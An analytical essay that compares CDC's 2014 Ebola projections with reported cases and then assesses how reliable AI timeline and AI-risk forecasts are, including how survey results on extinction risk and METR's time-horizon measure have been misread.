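The table compares the projections with reported cases, using the later checks in Washington and Meltzer's *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (2015) and CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015). None of the figures includes the correction for under-reporting.

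| Country and date in 2014 | Projected total | Reported total |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 9 September | 2,618 | 2,407 |
| Sierra Leone, 13 September | 1,505 | 1,620 |
| Liberia, 31 October | 23,000 | 6,525 |
| Liberia, 27 December | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone, 27 December | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The model did well over the first two weeks, but by the end of December its forecast was 28 times too high for Liberia and about a fifth too low for Sierra Leone. Over the whole epidemic, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone together had more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015, *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*).

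### Did the projection move governments?

CDC wanted the projection to prompt a response. Its *Questions and Answers*, released with the report, called the estimates "a warning and a call to action". Frieden and Damon (2015) later wrote in *Ebola in West Africa* that the model "was key to increasing the speed and scale" of the American and global response. Thomas Frieden was CDC's director and Inger Damon had co-written the projection, so they knew the events well but weren't neutral judges.

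CDC modellers Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues were more cautious in their own review, *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*. They wrote that officials recommended more aid because of the estimates "and other factors", including a United Nations assessment of what the countries needed. International aid rose from about $155 million to $2.2 billion by March 2015. Governments might have given more because of the projection, but also because thousands of people were dying.

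Jeremy Konyndyk, who led the response at the US Agency for International Development, puts the emphasis elsewhere in *Struggling with Scale* (2019), which draws on his own experience and interviews with 19 senior American and UN officials. In the summer, he writes, the infection of two American aid workers got the attention of the press and Congress. At the end of August he and Frieden visited Liberia, where the largest Ebola unit ever built was turning patients away every day. Officials there showed them a chart on which new cases were rising almost vertically. When they returned, Frieden warned the press that the outbreak was out of control, cabinet members began meeting regularly about it, and President Obama told them to do whatever was necessary.

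The published projection, dated 26 September, came too late to have started the American relief effort. CDC warned in its release statement that the numbers left out this effort, which was already under way, and did "not reflect current conditions", according to Infection Control Today's *CDC Develops New Modeling Tool*. But CDC's modellers had been giving officials estimates since early September. The projection probably strengthened the case for a response that was already growing, and nobody has shown how much smaller the response would have been without it.

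### A heeded warning or a poor model?

The best defence of the projection is that it assumed nobody would act, and people did. In January 2015, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the first estimates showed what could happen without action, and that treatment units, home-care kits and community education had since slowed the epidemic. Frieden and Damon also point to a CDC scenario that assumed people would act. It projected at least 10,000 cases in Liberia by late January, which is close to the roughly 8,500 the country reported.

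But the original report contained another scenario, in which isolation improved from 23 September and eventually reached more than 70% of patients. In that scenario, Liberia's epidemic peaked at 1,335 new cases a day, while the real peak was about 600 a week. Picking the scenario closer to the outcome afterwards makes the model look more accurate than it was, as it could with the Scenario Modeling Hub's projections.

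Frieden and Damon also infer from the shape of the real epidemic that the share of patients isolated must have risen roughly as the model assumed. This inference is circular, because testing the model's assumption about isolation requires a count of isolated patients that doesn't come from the model.

The timing is a bigger problem for the defence. Weekly cases in Liberia peaked in mid-September, and people who fell ill then had typically caught the virus about a week earlier. Governments that heard the CDC's first estimates in early September had almost no time to build and staff treatment units before the peak.

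Washington and Meltzer's results provide another test, although they used them to show that isolation worked. They ran the same model as if Liberia had isolated nobody from 23 September to the end of October, and estimated about 9,100 extra cases, for a total of roughly 15,300. The original projection for that date was 23,000, even though it assumed that some patients would be isolated. So by CDC's own model, isolation after 23 September explains only a little over half of the gap between the projection and the outcome. Either something had slowed the epidemic earlier or the projection was too steep from the start.

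Liberians may well have slowed the epidemic themselves. They had watched neighbours die and had good reason to avoid the sick and change how they buried the dead. Konyndyk calls the affected countries' own efforts the foundation of the eventual success, and thinks efforts to change behaviour could be expanded faster than medical care. In November 2014, the Department of Defense's *Executive Summary* (2014) attributed Liberia's improvement only "in part" to American intervention. If fear of the disease changed people's behaviour, the projection's assumption that behaviour would stay the same was wrong, which partly excuses the model but doesn't mean CDC's warning caused the slowdown.

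Other modellers had tried to allow for such changes. *Ebola Cases and Health System Demand in Liberia* (Drake, Kaul and colleagues, 2015) let behaviour and hospital care vary over time, and by the end of October *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* (Shaman, Yang and Kandula, 2014) reported some evidence of slowing growth in Liberia. But when Chretien and colleagues reviewed 66 modelling studies of the epidemic, most of the forecasts, like CDC's, were much too high.

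The projection was a poor guide to what happened in Liberia after the first few weeks, but the advice that came with it was good. CDC told governments to isolate patients quickly and warned that each month of delay would roughly triple the peak. Showing that delay would be very harmful didn't require a five-month extrapolation. The doubling time was enough, because cases that double every 20 days grow 2.8-fold in 30 days.

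### How to tell the difference

If a model projects 100,000 deaths and 40,000 people die, people may have heeded the warning, or the forecast may have been bad. Evaluators can't tell which from the two totals, so they have to check whether the model's assumptions held. If the modeller assumed that people would keep meeting as usual and they did, the model was wrong. If they stopped meeting, evaluators can put their actual behaviour into the original model, change nothing else, and see whether it projects about 40,000 deaths.

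The measurements of behaviour must come from outside the model. For Ebola, they might be records of occupied beds and safe burials. For COVID-19, they might be surveys of social contacts or mobile-phone data on people's movements. These are especially useful when data collection starts before the policy does.

Suppose a government orders a lockdown on day 10 of an epidemic, and patients reach hospital about ten days after infection. If admissions are below the projection on day 13, the lockdown can't be the reason. If phone data show that people began staying at home on day 2, their caution could explain the difference. If movements didn't change until day 10, the projection would probably have been too high even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

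Dates can also show whether people were responding to the forecast or to the disease. In December 2021, London Underground journeys had already dropped two days before SPI-M-O published its Omicron scenarios, so the published statement can't have caused the drop. But movement data can miss important changes, as they did in Britain in July 2021.

To give a forecast credit for saving lives, evaluators also need evidence that it changed someone's decision. Dated meeting minutes can help, especially if they record what officials planned to do before they saw the forecast. Comparing similar places that did and didn't receive the forecast would be even better, but a national government's forecast usually reaches everyone at once.

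### An excuse for any error

Modellers can excuse any forecast that turns out too high by saying that people listened to it and prevented the disaster. They could then claim success whether or not the disaster happens. Officials can use the same reasoning to praise themselves. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Responding to Global Health Crises* says that the American response helped bring Ebola under control, and notes that the total of 28,616 cases was well below the levels CDC's models had predicted. By that comparison, the same response would look even better if CDC's forecast had been higher.

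The excuse that people's response prevented the predicted disaster fails when nobody had done anything that could have prevented it. In 1976, swine flu had not spread beyond Fort Dix in the months before vaccination began, so the vaccination programme can't explain why there was no pandemic. The excuse is also weaker when the modellers had said that the response wouldn't be enough. *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola* projected an increasingly severe epidemic to the end of 2014, and found that better contact tracing and infection control would reduce cases but not stop the growth. To credit those measures with ending the epidemic, the modellers would have had to admit that they had underestimated them.

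Critics can make the opposite mistake and mock a projection just because its condition never came about, as some did with Report 9's figure of half a million deaths.

Modellers can make it harder to excuse a wrong forecast by claiming that people changed their behaviour in response to it. They can do this by publishing short-range forecasts alongside a long-range scenario and updating them often. Readers can then see when the epidemic departs from the projection and what had changed by that date. CDC's modellers produced weekly estimates from September 2014, but only for internal use. CDC published its comparison of the projected and reported totals in January 2015.

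## How much can AI timeline and risk forecasts tell a government?

Governments can learn a fair amount from AI forecasts about what AI systems will be able to do in the next year or two. The forecasts are a much weaker guide to when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. An epidemic forecaster can check a prediction of next month's deaths within weeks, but a researcher who expects AGI by 2045 may have retired before anyone can check that prediction. Nobody can show that any particular estimate of the chance of human extinction is right.

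### What do the forecasts rest on?

Four times since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers who publish at leading conferences when machines will reach various milestones. Respondents give three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030 or a 50% chance by 2045. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* If three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40% but the median is 20%, so two analysts could publish quite different dates from the same answers.

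The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Many of its questions concern the next year or two, so the Institute can compare the answers with what happened. Websites such as Metaculus collect and score forecasts from anyone who wants to take part.

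Other forecasters build models based on computing power. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020, which uses the human brain to estimate how much computation an AGI would need, then projects when that much will be available. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

T = ln(N/C) / ln(g)

Here T is the number of years until AGI, N is the computation needed to train it, C is the computation used in today's largest training run, and g is the factor by which C grows each year. If C grows fivefold a year, AGI is 5.7 years away if today's largest run is 10,000 times too small, and 14.3 years away if it is 10 billion times too small. If C only doubles each year, those gaps take 13 and 33 years to close.

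We know g fairly well for the past, but N is close to a guess. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, while estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The equation also assumes that enough computation will produce AGI, which is one of the main points of disagreement. Cotra's model originally gave a median of around 2050, and later analyses using newer trends in such models give dates around 2030.

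The simplest method is to extend a trend. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks taken from American job descriptions. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues calculate that, if recent trends continue, leading models will complete most such tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. This is a projection, like SPI-M-O's three-week estimates of hospital admissions, but it covers more than four years.

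### RAND's assessment

Sarma and colleagues reviewed all these methods and called the field immature. They found that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested the main computing models, and that no forecast of AGI had yet reached its date, so forecasters can't use past results to correct their probabilities. They were more impressed that surveys, forecasting platforms and computing models had all moved towards earlier dates. Metaculus's median forecast, for instance, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although its definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others.

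The report also discloses that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the text. The researchers supplied the outlines, checked the facts and citations, and revised the drafts. They say they caught references to papers that didn't exist, claims stated more confidently than in their sources, and passages that confused one concept with another.

They seem to have missed at least one confusion of that last kind. The report's summary correctly describes the milestone in AI Impacts' survey, high-level machine intelligence, as machines outperforming people at every task. But its chapter on methods says the survey asked about machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a far lower bar. A human author could have made the same mistake. It doesn't undermine the report's main criticisms, which anyone can check against the methods, but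 it is a reason to consult the survey directly about what it asked.

### Why do the dates differ so much?

The table shows the date by which each group thought its milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on AI Impacts' fourth survey, and the 2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

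| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 |
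| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

AI Impacts also told researchers in its 2023 survey to assume that science would continue without disruption. Its dates therefore don't account for the possibility of a war over Taiwan's chip factories or a worldwide ban on large training runs.

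The 69-year gap between the first two rows is strange. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labour also requires companies to deploy the technology. But the survey asked when occupations would become automatable, not when employers would automate them. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, questions whether researchers really expect the world to have such machines and leave them idle for generations. It notes that even the researchers who ran the survey were confused by the result.

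The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey, and according to Portfolio, the researchers who ran it don't know why it is so large. A plausible explanation is that "every task" makes people think of software and "every occupation" makes them think of plumbers and nurses. If so, many respondents were reacting to the wording rather than reporting a settled view. A minister told only that "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2042" should know that researchers who were asked a different question put the same milestone, or something very close to it, at the end of the century.

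LEAP's 2050 date is also easy to misread, because it applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that a median probability of 80%. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The experts' 75% date, which depends on the same condition, was 2065, so the overall chance by then is 60%. If the chance rises steadily between those years, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

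The Forecasting Research Institute's standard requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post describes the standard as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work, which is even harder to meet. The Institute presumably showed its panel only one wording, but a reader of the post can't be sure which.

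The question is also about what the panellists will say, rather than whether AGI will exist. The Institute once misreported the answers to a question worded this way. It had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because if every panellist were certain that exactly 23% would say so, the chance of a majority saying so would be zero. Critics pointed this out, and the Institute corrected the wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

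Some researchers think AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the website Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI in October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll was small and we don't know how representative it was. Still, epidemiologists would be unlikely to disagree this much about whether an epidemic they were forecasting had already happened.

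### Five tests

This table compares short-range epidemic forecasts with the two kinds of AI forecast that governments hear most about.

| Test | Weekly COVID-19 deaths | The date of AGI | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a known mechanism? | Yes. Most people who will die soon are already infected | Partly. More computation has improved AI, but nobody knows how much AGI needs | No. People disagree about every step |
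| Is feedback fast? | Within weeks | Only for nearer milestones | No |
| Do people agree on the outcome? | Mostly. Deaths are counted, with some delays | No | Extinction is clear, but many surveys add other disasters |
| Are the forecasters independent? | Partly. Teams shared data and assumptions | Partly. They watch the same few companies | Partly. They know the same arguments |
| Is there a scored record? | Yes, covering millions of predictions | Only for nearer milestones | No |

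Epidemic forecasters did not do very well on all of these, but the CDC could tell from their record when to stop posting case forecasts. An AGI forecast can't be shown wrong in that way until its date has passed.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is stronger evidence because it appeared across several independent methods, but the methods are less independent than this suggests. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all saw the release of ChatGPT, and many read one another's forecasts. If a few impressive products misled them all about the pace of progress, their dates would have moved together. As with the COVID-19 models, averaging the forecasts would not remove a shared error.

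Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies building the most advanced systems. Company researchers may be biased by their salaries and shares, but they also see results that outsiders don't, and interviews can't show which explains the difference.

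AI Impacts' survey probably underrepresents researchers at these companies, because the companies publish less than they used to at the conferences where it finds respondents. For the 2024 edition, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, got replies from about 10% and analysed 1,580 responses. Its lead researcher argues in its *FAQ* that critics have misunderstood the methods and underrate the survey. A low response rate needn't bias the results, and in 2023 most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. But AI Impacts can't easily check whether people with dramatic views about AI were more likely to respond.

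Experts disagree widely even when they answer the same question with the same definition. In early results from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A minister who consults only one expert will therefore see only part of the uncertainty, even if that expert is honest about their doubts.

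### What is the record so far?

Forecasters have made enough short-range predictions about AI that people can begin to score them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored predictions covering the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better but still underestimated it. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

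Todd also counted his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecasts, but AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best system had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

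The forecasts were furthest off on unsolved mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to confirm the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts were less surprised as a group, since they had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. But a quarter of them put the chance at 30% or lower, and another quarter at 81% or higher.

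Forecasts have also gone out of date while people were still making them. Experts surveyed by LEAP in April and May 2026 predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours, with 80% success. The published record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. By Todd's account, that model had reached that level in April, so part of the error may have come from panellists starting with an old measurement.

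All this is good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's performance on tests in 2025 and 2026, but weaker evidence that they generally underestimate AI. The misses are not independent, because the same faster trend, which began in 2024, raised scores in both mathematics and programming. Todd says that early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether that trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the slower one. If progress had slowed, many of the same forecasts would have been too high.

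Other forecasts were right, and some may have been too high. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Todd predicted that AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, but he thinks this may be an overestimate, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in July. Three of the five formal forecasts that he scored against his own intervals were inside them, and two were much too low. Five forecasts are far too few to show whether someone is well calibrated.

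Governments should probably give company leaders' short-range predictions more weight than the leaders' financial interest suggests, given how they did in Todd's comparison. But he assessed their public statements, which are vaguer than survey answers and leave more room to decide afterwards which predictions were correct. A company leader who wanted to be judged fairly could submit forecasts to a panel like LEAP under the same rules as everyone else.

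### Why doesn't success on benchmarks validate a date for AGI?

Suppose two forecasters predicted that AI would solve 94% of FrontierMath by September 2026. One thinks AGI will follow in 2028, because a system that good at mathematics will soon be able to do most research. The other thinks it will take until 2060, because mathematics problems have definite answers and most problems at work don't. Their predictions about the benchmark were equally accurate, so we can't use the result to judge which of them is right about AGI.

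Benchmark scores are evidence about when AGI will arrive if they would differ depending on how close it is. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 20%, and believes a rapid rise in scores is three times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the rise should increase their estimate to about 43%. So people who were surprised by recent progress have a good reason to expect AGI sooner than they did. How much sooner depends on that factor of three, which comes from a theory about how benchmarks relate to AGI, not from the benchmarks themselves.

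Benchmark scores may be only loosely related to real-world effects. Developers can tune a system to a well-known test, and Sarma and colleagues cite evidence that questions from widely used tests have appeared in training data. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because the best systems score close to the maximum. Mathematics scores also reached forecast levels years early, while employment and GDP changed roughly as forecasters expected.

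The AI Futures Project, whose members published the scenario AI 2027, makes some of the most detailed timeline forecasts. One of them is for when a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The project used to base this date on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it's unclear what length would correspond to that milestone, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. That is closer to what they want to predict, but they still have to decide how large a speed-up would count as reaching the milestone.

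The group's forecast dates have moved a lot in a year. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

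METR said it would not be surprised by progress at 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Progress that used to take 24 months would take 18 months at the low end, 12 at the central estimate and eight at the high end. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz considered the same evidence and put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many people were reacting to news they should have anticipated months earlier.

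Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, and the AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. A series of changes in one direction is more suspicious. Changes in a good forecast should be hard to predict, because forecasters who expect next year's evidence to make their date earlier should make it earlier now. The median date for machines that beat people at every task moved earlier with each new edition of AI Impacts' survey, from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. Three changes are too few to prove that researchers adjust too slowly, but they are consistent with slow adjustment. The 2042 figure comes from December 2024, before most of the progress that Todd describes, so the same researchers would quite possibly give an earlier date today.

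A government can learn something from the spread of AI timeline forecasts, but it can't build a plan around a date that moves by years between one budget and the next. In 2026, informed people gave serious chances to AGI, or something close to it, arriving in 2027, in the 2030s and after 2050, and the evidence doesn't rule out any of these.

### Three kinds of 10%

Forecasts of AI catastrophe have all the problems of AGI forecasts and some others. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said in the interview that nobody knows how to estimate that chance (quoted in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times Australia, 2026).

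The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey also gave 10%, but for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report in which more than 270 experts put a 10% chance on AI causing over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years without more safeguards. A bad computer virus could cause $100 billion in losses without threatening anyone's life. Someone who sees "10%" in three headlines could easily think three groups of experts agree, but the groups answered very different questions.

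A few responses can also make a large difference to the survey's median of 10%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one popular answer to the next when only a few people change their minds. Its rise from 5% a year earlier may therefore not mean that researchers' estimates generally doubled. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If slightly more than one in 100 respondents had switched from that group to 5%, the median would have fallen below 10%.

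### Should governments ignore these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and since reissued with a new preface, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. That works because asteroids obey well-understood physical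 laws, and no comparable theory covers AI companies, governments and machines that don't yet exist.

Forecasts of AI risk rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that quoting such judgements as percentages launders "vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They object to governments using these numbers to impose burdens on people, for example by restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify. They say a democratic government must be able to explain why it limits people's freedom, and that citing a forecaster's 10% estimate doesn't explain it. They don't accuse forecasters of dishonesty or object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the forecasting project LEAP.

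Experience can't tell us which forecasters to believe. If one person puts the chance of extinction this century at 1% and another at 10%, they put the chance of survival at 99% and 90%. Survival to 2100 is then only 1.1 times as likely on the first view as on the second, so it would be only weak evidence for the first. Debate doesn't settle the matter either. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

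But a government that refuses to use a number still acts as if it had one. A country of 100 million people that values each life at $5 million would lose at least $500 trillion if they all died in an extinction. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would remove 1% of whatever risk exists. By the cost-loss rule, the programme is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above 0.2% ($10 billion divided by 1% of $500 trillion). If ministers reject it, they are acting as if the chance were lower than that, or as if the programme wouldn't work. Neither belief has a better foundation than the forecasters' estimates, and others can't challenge it because it hasn't been written down.

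Without a number, officials also describe risk in words, and the wording can become stronger as people pass it on. This happened in the swine flu memos of 1976. An explicit probability of 2% to 20% would have been much harder to exaggerate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own example weakens their argument. They say we wouldn't take them seriously if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. We would dismiss that prediction because we are confident that the true chance is tiny. But we didn't reach that judgement by either of the methods they consider reliable, since there are no past landings to count and no accepted theory of alien behaviour. They could reply that this supports ranking dangers by the quality of the reasons behind them, which doesn't require percentages. Such a ranking would help in choosing which danger to study first, but would be less helpful in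 deciding how much to spend.

Governments often don't need a precise probability either. Someone who believes in a 1% risk and someone who believes in a 10% risk should both support the safety programme in the example, so ministers needn't decide between them. But if the programme cost $250 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and the decision would depend on a disagreement that nobody knows how to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against costly restrictions than against cheap precautions, many of which would be sensible at almost any probability that people seriously defend.

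It also applies to the share of the risk that the programme would remove, which gets much less attention than the chance of extinction. The calculation assumed 1%. If the programme would remove only 0.01%, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 20%, and neither someone who believes in a 1% risk nor someone who believes in a 10% risk should pay for it. Anyone who proposes a safety measure should have to explain why it would work, and so far no one has a record of past successes to support that explanation either.

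## How have AI forecasts been misread?

Four claims about AI have reached far more people than the evidence behind them: that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction, that AI can do several hours' work, that a group of forecasters predicted superintelligence in 2027, and that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. Each lost part of its meaning as people repeated it, and in some cases the original authors made this easier.

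### Half of AI researchers

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, asked New York Times readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They said a survey had asked over 700 top academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" about AI risk, and that half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) compared AI to an approaching asteroid in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. He wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and later in the article he referred to "half of all AI researchers".

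Both articles link to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at one of two machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (17%) replied. Three of its questions concerned disaster:

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A long-run effect on humanity that is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming machines come to outperform people at every task | 559 | 5% |
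| Future AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 162 | 10% |

The response counts come from Sundin's critique *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, first published by the news site Warp News. The famous 50% figure comes from the last question, where 81 of the 162 respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

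Harari and colleagues attributed the result to more than 700 people instead of 162. They also left out the words about human inability to control AI, so their description fits the second question better, and the median answer to that question was half as high. Tegmark mentioned extinction but not disempowerment. People who had permanently lost power to machines might still be alive, so a respondent could answer 10% and think extinction much less likely.

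AI Impacts contributed to the confusion. It put the last two questions under the headings "Extinction from AI" and "Extinction from human failure to control AI", although both also covered disempowerment. Its summary gave the number of people who took the survey but not the number who answered each question. It did point out that the two medians were inconsistent, since extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. It suggested that the cause might be chance, because different people answered each question, or the tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

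Sundin erred in the other direction when he divided 162 by 4,271 and announced that the question had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts had shown each question to only a random subset of respondents. If all 4,271 people had replied, the same share of them had seen the question, and nobody had refused to answer it, Sundin's method would still have given a response rate of 22%. The relevant rate is close to the survey's overall response rate of 17%. In the 2023 edition, according to AI Impacts, people who saw a question answered it 96% of the time on average. The group's lead researcher blames such misunderstandings partly on its "terse" account of the 2022 survey.

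A random sample of 162 people is large enough to give a rough answer. If half of them choose 10% or more, the 95% confidence interval for the whole group runs from about 42% to 58%. A bigger worry is that the 17% who replied may have differed from those who didn't. AI Impacts has some evidence on this from 2023, when the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5% among respondents who had given the social effects of very advanced AI little or no thought. Those respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey because the subject frightened them.

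In the 2023 edition, between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. So "half" was at the top of the range that this much larger survey later found. A careful writer in 2023 could have said that nearly half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, since 48% of the 559 people who answered the first question did. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, now uses almost this wording, although it calls the respondents conference "attendees" and implies that all 738 answered.

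Even an accurate version reports only some of the results. On the same question, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance. Sundin points out that 20% gave an extremely *good* outcome at least an even chance, compared with 9% for an extremely bad one. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome was 14%, almost three times the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high numbers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that a median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticised the 2023 edition, reported that half of the respondents gave 5% or more. That describes a similar set of answers to "half give 10%", though it sounds much milder.

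The comparisons to a plane and an asteroid made the survey seem more authoritative than it was, because aircraft engineers can test a wing until it breaks and astronomers can calculate an orbit. Sundin objects that nobody has a blueprint for the AI in question, so asking today's researchers about it is like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. That is a good reason to distrust the researchers' 10% estimate, but it isn't evidence that the AI would be safe.

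AI Impacts' lead researcher draws a more modest conclusion, that the survey disproves the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. She describes the numbers as rough estimates that warrant closer analysis of the risks, not as exact figures to act on.

### Nearly five hours of work

METR's time horizon has a similar problem, because a short description of it leaves out most of what it means. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people doing the same tasks. For each system it then fits a curve of this form:

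P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t, and b controls how quickly P falls as t increases. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is 50%.

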